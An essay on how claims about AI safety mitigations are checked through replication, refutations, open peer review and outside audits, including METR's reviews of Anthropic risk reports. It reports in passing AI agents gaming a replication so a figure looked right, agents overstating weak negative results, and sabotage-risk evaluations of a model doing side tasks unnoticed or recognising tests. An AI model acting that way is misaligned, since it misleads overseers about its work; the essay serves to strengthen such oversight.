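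Other tools compare the paper with its code, which could reveal, for instance, that the untreated model got more attempts. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 AI models on 92 real mismatches between papers and code, and the best models found 46.7% of them. In *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 found 58.7% of the mismatches, and about 92% of its reports were correct. Splitting the work among several AI agents raised the share found to 75% but lowered the share of correct reports to 74%. The finished system also filters out false alarms, and it improved on the simpler methods.

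AI agents can also rerun experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 NeurIPS papers and asked them to reproduce one result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that released everything, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. None of the agents used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so agents with stronger models would probably do better. Most failed attempts stopped with much of their computing budget unused, so a failure doesn't show that the paper was wrong.

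Agents can also disagree. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 conference papers. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, different teams got conflicting results.

Checking the code and rerunning the experiment can expose mistakes that no one could find in the text, but neither step checks whether the test itself was a good one. An agent that reran the invented paper's experiment perfectly would again get about 2 harmful answers in 200, because it would use the same weak prompts.

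## Replication and published refutations

Researchers call several different activities "replication", and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) treats the word as interchangeable with "reproducibility". For mitigation claims, it helps to keep three activities apart:

| Activity | Overstatement it can expose | Overstatement it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the authors' code | A miscounted result, or one that depends on a lucky run | A broad claim based on a weak test |
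| Repeating the experiment on new models or data | A claim about language models in general that holds for only one | A claim of robustness based on attacks that are weak on every model |
| Testing the claim under harder conditions | A claim of robustness that holds only against weak attacks | A mistake in the original numbers |

Only the harder test of the hypothetical method in the previous section showed how often a determined attacker could still succeed. On a different model, the method might allow 25 harmful answers in 200 instead of 2, which would suggest that it doesn't work equally well on every model.

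Someone can also rebuild a method from its description, without the authors' code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this for 48 social science papers, giving them the original data and a summary of the methods but not the code or the results. If a rebuilt mitigation fails while the authors' version works, the result may depend on a detail missing from the paper.

It's best to rerun the original experiment before making it harder. Otherwise, if a defence fails against a new attack, the cause may be a mistake in the tester's setup. Qi and colleagues largely ruled this out for TAR, because the published figures fell within the range of their own repeated runs.

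### How rare independent checks are

In the pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie also checked whether each cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attacks on its central claim. None did (95% interval 0% to 27.8%), and Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common.

This is probably true, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Only one person coded the papers, and the interval assumes a random sample, which the pilot didn't use. The measure also misses checks made after publication. The first TAR paper would count as unchecked, although at least two other groups later re-tested it. Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two coders, but it will also miss later checks if the measure stays the same.

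Only four of the ten papers reported their own worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where attacks are the subject of the research. The other six, on learning from human feedback and on interpretability, reported no such results and had no outside check.

No larger count of independent checks on safety papers appears to exist. The larger studies cover machine learning in general and measure whether outsiders can repeat results, not how often they try. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to inspect the code for 100 randomly chosen papers. The agent found released code for 87 of them, but only 8 had code that it could find for every result it traced. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 1.7% of them incorrect.

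SAI, co-founded by the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to reproduce all 168 papers that the conference ICML had chosen for oral presentation in 2026. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that SAI completed 105 full attempts. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in 8.

That doesn't mean the claims in the other 97 papers were mostly false. Common problems included code that wouldn't run, missing files and incomplete instructions. Reproduction rates also depend heavily on the threshold for counting a paper as reproduced. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* cites a study by Raff, who reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers by writing code from scratch. In another study it cites, researchers reproduced 86% of papers that shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone.

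### The proposal for a refutations track

A result can be correct and easy to reproduce while the conclusions drawn from it are misleading. This is partly why Schaeffer and colleagues propose a track for "Refutations and Critiques" and not just for reproducibility.

Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, addressed an important part of the original work, and improved the scientific record. They would reject complaints about minor details. The original authors could respond, possibly over several rounds, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticised.

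Schaeffer and colleagues released an example submission critiquing a paper that ICLR had chosen for oral presentation in 2025. They use the paper's evidence and further experiments with its code to argue that the evidence doesn't support the paper's central claim. They stand by their analysis but ask readers to treat the critique as an illustration of the format.

Conferences already accept critiques as ordinary papers. A 2021 critique re-evaluated more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning and found that many of the claimed improvements weren't real. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers are often indifferent to work that criticises a paper they don't care about. Some reviewers also have ties to the original paper.

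A refutations track can't help much with a claim too vague to test. Nicholas Carlini complained that the developers of InstaHide, a method for protecting private data, called it private "without ever saying what that means". Without a definition, he couldn't write a paper refuting the claim.

### What conferences have done since

Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track, but no large machine learning conference seems to have adopted it under that name. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018, has taken the closest step so far. In its early editions, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported their results. University courses used it to teach students how to test published work.

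The organisers gradually gave these reports more formal recognition. They first published them in ReScience, a journal for reproducibility studies, and switched in 2023 to the machine learning journal TMLR. They held their first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025, and the programme then became an official track of NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS welcomes confirmations, partial failures and complete failures, as well as studies that test the limits of a claim or apply it to new models.

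That scope covers much of what a refutations track would do, but NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* has important limits. NeurIPS considers only papers that TMLR has already accepted, and it doesn't include them in its proceedings. The call also includes no promise of a link from the original paper to the critique. Submissions must concern papers published in leading conferences or journals since 2025, so a re-test of a safety claim in a company's system card probably wouldn't qualify.

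### Replication by AI agents

Agents could make replication much cheaper, if people can trust their results. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from papers:

1. They took 310 figures from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and on AI for science, and blanked out each figure in its paper.
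2. They gave the agent 60 minutes and a seventh of one graphics processor to run the experiment and draw the figure. If the full experiment was too big, the agent had to run a smaller version. It could ask GPT-5.5 to write code.
3. An AI judge compared the new figure with the original and inspected the agent's work. It scored the visual match, the support for the paper's claim, the experiment itself, the use of computing power, and whether the agent had cheated.

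Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. It had trained on the machine learning tasks, so the 60% is the better guide to how it would do on new papers. Both figures only compare Faraday's scores with those of other agents, so neither is the share of papers it replicated.

The AI judge's rankings also agreed only weakly with those of human experts, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical ranking. Two experts agreed with each other at only 0.30, so people find this kind of work hard to rank too. The researchers had picked tasks on which two versions of the AI judge disagreed, which made these tasks harder than average to judge.

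Falck and colleagues warn against treating Faraday's failures as evidence of problems in the original research. It failed to replicate several results that they are confident were sound. A simple calculation shows why the warning makes sense. Suppose an agent reproduces 40% of sound results and 5% of unsound ones. Then:

- a success multiplies the odds that the result is sound by 8 (40/5)
- a failure multiplies the odds that it is unsound by only about 1.6 (95/60)

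A failed replication would be much more informative if the agent could reproduce 95% of sound results, because the failure would then multiply the odds that the result is unsound by 19. The best agent in the test by Salunkhe and colleagues reached only 41%.

An agent's success can also mislead. In one of Falck and colleagues' examples, a GPT-5.5 agent had to train a small neural network to produce a regular rhythm. Training failed at first, so the agent set up the network to favour the expected behaviour and then chose the saved version that showed it best. The resulting figure looked right but provided little evidence about whether the original method worked.

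One way to measure these errors is to test agents on papers whose reproducibility is already known. Kohler and colleagues used papers that humans had successfully reproduced. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, built 221 tasks on a similar principle, because earlier tests had not separated the agent's mistakes from problems in the original materials. A similar set for AI safety would need both mitigations that work as claimed and mitigations that people have broken.

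### Cost, credit and access

According to Huxiu, the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML papers was about $8,900, and for 17 papers it was more than $100,000. Many jailbreak defences should cost less to re-test, since testers mainly need to send prompts to an already trained model. Safeguards against fine-tuning cost more because testers have to train the model again for each attack.

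Researchers also get little credit for this work. Conferences mostly reward novelty, and a replication doesn't introduce a new method or beat a record. Schaeffer and colleagues describe someone who found that a popular comparison of training methods was unfair because the baseline was badly tuned. He posted the finding on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, saying the research community wouldn't value one. Another critique, published in the online journal Distill, has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

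Rewarding confirmations and refutations equally helps keep participants from favoring either result. In Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a contest in which people used coding agents to check ICML papers, a falsified claim earned as many points as a verified one, although there was a separate $500 award for the best falsification or negative result.

Even with money and credit for replication, outsiders may be unable to repeat a test on a closed model, because the company can change or withdraw it first. Some of the papers that SAI checked relied on public models that had since gone offline. If the authors saved the model's answers, outsiders can still score them with a better judge, but they can't try a new attack. If the authors also tested the mitigation on an open-weight model, others could attack that model later. Companies could also keep retired versions available to approved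 testers.

Without such access, replicators will mostly test small open models. This leaves out many of the most important claims, such as OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

### When the refutation is wrong

Refutations can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a critique of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defence for image classifiers. The critics first claimed that the defence wasn't robust, then found errors in their experiments and revised their claims. An early version of a refutation can spread as widely as an overstated original result, especially if the defence is famous.

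AI agents may produce many more faulty refutations. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, plus computing credits. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

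Two papers aren't many, and newer models may have better judgement. Still, a small test that finds no effect can mislead, whoever runs it. Suppose a mitigation halves the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 10%. If a tester sends 20 independent prompts to each model, there is about a 25% chance that the treated model will give at least as many harmful answers as the untreated one, which could lead the tester to report that the mitigation does nothing.

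Abid reports that reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications in the ICML contest. Others held up, including one that exposed a flawed theorem about robustness, and some authors have begun making corrections.

A reply to a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, listed 405 claims that some entries had marked verified and others had marked falsified. The same AI judge assessed all of them. In one case, a participant tested a mathematical claim at the exact endpoint of its range and found that it failed there. Another tested mostly values inside the range, dismissed a miss near the endpoint as slow convergence, and reported success. The judge accepted both reports because each was consistent with its own evidence. Likewise, one successful attack within the scope of a claim about a mitigation outweighs any number of failed attacks.

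Some entries barely tested the paper. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a paper on a way of running language models on very long texts, but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only ten maths problems. That test could neither support nor refute the method. JIghomena labelled the work "toy-scale", but someone who saw only a count of attempted reproductions would not know that.

A successful attack is often easy to demonstrate, which gives critics of a mitigation an advantage over critics of most other results. They can send the attack to the developers, privately if it is dangerous, and the developers can run it and read the model's answer. A claim that a mitigation "didn't help" is harder to check because it needs a large enough sample, the same judge for both models, and proof that the critics installed the mitigation correctly. In either case, critics should contact the authors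 before publishing, since the authors may quickly spot a mistake.

### What to replicate first

Most current projects choose papers by prestige. SAI chose papers that ICML had singled out, and Falck and colleagues chose well-known ones. Schaeffer and colleagues would also favour critiques of influential work. This makes sense for correcting the scientific literature, but it can select a famous defence that has no effect on any product and miss a rarely cited one that a company relies on heavily.

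For safety, a better rule is to start where a re-test is most likely to prevent a costly mistake:

expected benefit = chance that the re-test changes a decision × loss avoided if it does

Here are three invented claims, each of which would cost $10,000 to re-test:

| Claim | Chance of changing a decision | Loss avoided | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous defence stops jailbreaks, but no product uses it | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
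| A filter stops prompt injection in a product with several other safeguards | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| A safeguard survives fine-tuning, and a company will release a model's weights because of it | 10% | $50 million | $5 million |

The famous defence might have a 60% chance of failing the re-test, but few people would act differently if it failed. The third claim should be re-tested first, even if it is much more likely to be true. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but rough guesses are enough when the expected benefits differ this much.

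Downloaded weights can't be recalled, so the re-test of the third claim needs to happen before the release. The re-test of the prompt-injection filter is less urgent because the company could update the filter later.

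## Open peer review and outside auditors

Few people will re-test a given mitigation, but anyone who reads the paper can point out that its abstract claims too much. Supporters of open peer review hope that making reviews public will produce more and better criticism of this kind. When a company can't publish its evidence, an outside auditor can examine it in confidence and publish a verdict.

### Forms of open review

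A journal can open its peer review in several ways, and can adopt one without the others. It can publish the reviewers' reports without naming the reviewers, as *Nature* announced in June 2025 it would do for every paper it publishes. It can ask reviewers to sign their reports, so that the authors or the public know who wrote them. Or it can let anyone comment, before it decides whether to accept a paper or after publication.

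The large AI conferences keep reviewers anonymous but differ in what else they show the public. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, describe three policies:

| Policy | Reviews the public can read | Rejected papers | Public comments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | Stay private | Never | ICML until 2025 |
| Partially open | Those of accepted papers | Stay private unless the authors choose otherwise | After the decision, under the commenter's own name | NeurIPS |
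| Fully open | All | Stay public | From submission onwards, anonymously if the commenter prefers | ICLR |

Published reviews can help readers even if openness doesn't make reviewers more careful. If a reviewer asked for an adaptive test and the authors never ran one, a reader can learn this from the review but probably not from the abstract.

### Trials at medical journals

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled randomised trials in which journals told some reviewers that the authors or other reviewers would learn their names. These reviewers wrote slightly better reports, by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24). The average named reviewer's report was therefore better than about 56% of the anonymous ones.

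Named reviewers were also less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.56, interval 0.33 to 0.94), although the trials varied a lot. At this ratio, if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36%. They may have been fairer, or they may have been afraid of offending authors, which would be a serious drawback for catching overstated claims.

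The *BMJ* ran two of the best-known trials of open peer review. In the first, published in 1999, it asked reviewers to reveal their identities to authors. According to ASAPbio, a group that promotes open practices in biology, this had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, but more reviewers declined to take part. In the second, *Effect on peer review* (2010), van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told some reviewers that the journal might put their signed reports on its website. EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), a summary by an association of science editors, reports that this had no important effect on quality, but may have reduced the number of willing reviewers and increased the time spent on each review. The *BMJ* still thought the ethical case for openness outweighed these drawbacks.

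Publishing review reports without reviewers' names seems to put off fewer reviewers. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied five journals that began publishing reports. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but it also fell at similar journals that hadn't changed their policy. After accounting for this trend, the researchers found no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or speed.

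Only 8.1% of the reviewers let the journals print their names, and their recommendations were more positive than those of the other reviewers. Someone who read only the signed reports would therefore get an overly favourable impression of the papers.

None of these results shows whether open review removes overstated claims. The trials mostly measured general qualities of the reviewers' reports, such as how constructive they were, and Bruce and colleagues didn't pool counts of the errors reviewers found.

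Adding a specialist reviewer may help more than opening reviews to the public. In two trials at a Spanish medical journal, covering 105 manuscripts, an extra reviewer who checked the statistics improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (interval 0.19 to 0.98). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.14 for open review, because it measures the quality of manuscripts, not of reviewers' reports. AI conferences could similarly assign each mitigation paper a reviewer who checks only the attacks, the baseline and the judge.

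### What AI conferences add

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of openness at an AI conference. Rao and colleagues instead used AI to assess 4,244 reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The ICLR reviews were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete, but reviewers at the two conferences did not differ significantly in how well they supported their criticisms.

Openness may not explain even these small gaps. The two conferences had different reviewers and papers. Both also publish reviews, so comparing them doesn't compare open reviewing with closed reviewing. The public NeurIPS reviews come mostly from accepted papers.

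In a survey of 2,385 researchers by the same team, 48% said the prospect of publication gave them more reason to write a good review. Most reviewers said openness didn't change how critical they were, while 12% said it made them more critical and 6% less. But among those who most feared being identified, about 26% said it made them less critical and 17% more. A reviewer who might later apply for a job at the company behind a safety paper could easily be in this group.

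In a survey of people involved in ICLR 2025, more than 80% of respondents wanted conferences to publish the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27% wanted them to publish all rejected papers. Many worried that later reviewers would hold the first rejection against a paper, and 28% of authors said they sometimes avoided fully open conferences for reasons like this. The survey probably missed some researchers who avoid such conferences altogether.

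Their worry is reasonable, but keeping rejections private makes mitigation claims harder to check. A rejected paper can stay on arXiv and keep getting cited, and its reviews may be the only place where experts explained what was wrong with it.

The growth of the conferences is also straining peer review, and publishing a hurried review doesn't make it more careful. *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset* (2025) reports that submissions to ICLR grew from fewer than 500 in 2017 to over 11,600 in 2025, and that the number of reviewers didn't keep pace.

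### How few people comment

Voluntary comments are rare even on important papers. Oikonomidi and colleagues checked PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on research, for their 66 pairs of COVID-19 preprints and journal articles. They found no comments on 92% of the preprints or 95% of the articles, even though many people had reason to read these papers in the first year of the pandemic. They checked within months of publication, so they would have missed later comments.

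A lack of comments is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that 10% of flawed papers and 3% of sound ones attract a comment. Finding no comments on a paper then lowers the odds that it is flawed by only about 7%.

AI researchers, too, are wary of commenting. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 32% said they weren't comfortable commenting on papers they had no part in, 44% would do so only anonymously, and 24% would use their names. About 30% of authors said that outside comments helped them improve a paper, compared with about 60% in a similar survey in 2013. Anonymity brings in more commenters, but some respondents complained that authors use it to praise their own papers and rivals use it to attack those papers.

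A conference or funder that wants criticism of a particular safety claim will probably have to ask someone to write it. Asking is even more necessary for companies' own reports, because volunteers can't see much of the evidence.

### Four levels of audit

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that experts review sensitive evidence in confidence, one paper at a time, while Brundage and colleagues propose audits of whole companies. The auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several contributors to the Brundage paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI systems, so they have an interest in the proposal being adopted.

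The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit takes on trust:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditors can assess | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
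| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions that the auditors can't check | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception by the company | The same range, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. An AAL-1 auditor might attack the filter but accept the company's claim that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor might also check internal records to see which products use the filter and how often staff switch it off. An AAL-4 auditor would need to be able to tell whether the company had built a stronger filter just for the audit.

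Depending on the level, auditors could ask to see a model's internals, how the company trained the model and used its computing power, and records of the company's decisions. They could also interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, so they wouldn't be stuck with a weak static test.

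### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the clearest example of what access can add. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. That claim is about what a model can't do rather than about a mitigation, but it is just as hard for outsiders to check.

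Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to settle whether it met the company's autonomy threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met the threshold.

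METR saw the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results of monitoring for faster AI research. It found several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.
- Five employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Four then agreed that the model fell short, but the fifth never directly answered the question.
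- The question asked about "modest" improvements, but Anthropic's report left out that word, which made the result look slightly stronger.
- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a risk level in or out, and one heading mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see".

The missing answer and the missing word are small overstatements, and a reader of the public report could not have found either. The 50% option is a bigger problem, because even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" wouldn't show that the risk was very low.

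METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science during months of public use. A summary that said only "METR agreed with Anthropic" would be true but would omit the main criticism.

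METR published two versions of this review. The updated one drops the complaints about the missing answer and the missing word, because METR expected Anthropic to fix them. METR (2026) recommends reading the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Both versions include the criticism of the survey's design.

Anthropic made more changes in response to an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report covered the risk that Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that helped bring about a catastrophe. METR read five passages that the public couldn't see, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic's central argument considered misalignment arising from reinforcement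 learning but not from other stages of training.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It still doubted that the alignment tests were strong evidence, because the model might have recognised them as tests. It also thought Anthropic had shown too little about the limits of the model's abilities.

Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. The model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

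### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, but it let both appear. The only redaction was one minor point, which METR reworded because it revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. Still, a veto makes the published reviews harder to interpret, because a company could block the harsh ones. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

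Redactions cause less trouble if the reviewer can tell readers whether the redacted material matters. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stating that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

Companies also largely decide whether a review happens. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. If a company can skip a review, it can also choose the reviewer it expects to be most lenient.

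Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a company and an audit firm. They also propose new ways of paying auditors, since an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. One option would be for companies to pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign the auditors, so that companies couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

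### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives two accounts of a case in which this went wrong. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

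The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that they feared how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

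The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. Korbak could have broken a rule about what to share while doing his job, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more harshly because the subject was embarrassing. Either way, other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less.

A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, which employees may speak to the auditor and what they may share. It could also promise not to punish honest mistakes in communicating with the auditor, and let the auditor report any interference. Such an agreement would also protect the company's secrets, because employees wouldn't have to guess what they could share.

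### Capture, leaks and a shortage of auditors

An auditor who needs a company's cooperation next year may go easy on it this year. METR's blunt criticism of the employee survey shows that this doesn't always happen, but reviews that a company agreed to and could have vetoed aren't a fair sample. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would also need protection from industry influence to avoid the same problem.

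Giving outsiders access also makes it more likely that working jailbreaks, or training methods that could help a competitor, will leak. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with security firms they hire to break into their systems, so the risk seems manageable for most material. The risk is a better reason to limit who sees the most dangerous details than to refuse audits.

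The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix. METR took more than seven weeks, from March 6 to April 27, 2026, to review one section of one Anthropic report. By the time it published the review on May 8, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover. METR also said it lacked the expertise to judge parts of the argument that involved cybersecurity or biological and chemical weapons. It was hiring heavily at the time, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would make it harder to recruit from AI companies.

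Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could share an audit, so that each can check what the others miss. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An auditor testing a jailbreak filter, for example, could state that the result holds only until the company changes the filter or puts it on a new model. Auditors could then spend their time on the changes most likely to make a safeguard fail, and customers would know when a result no longer applied.
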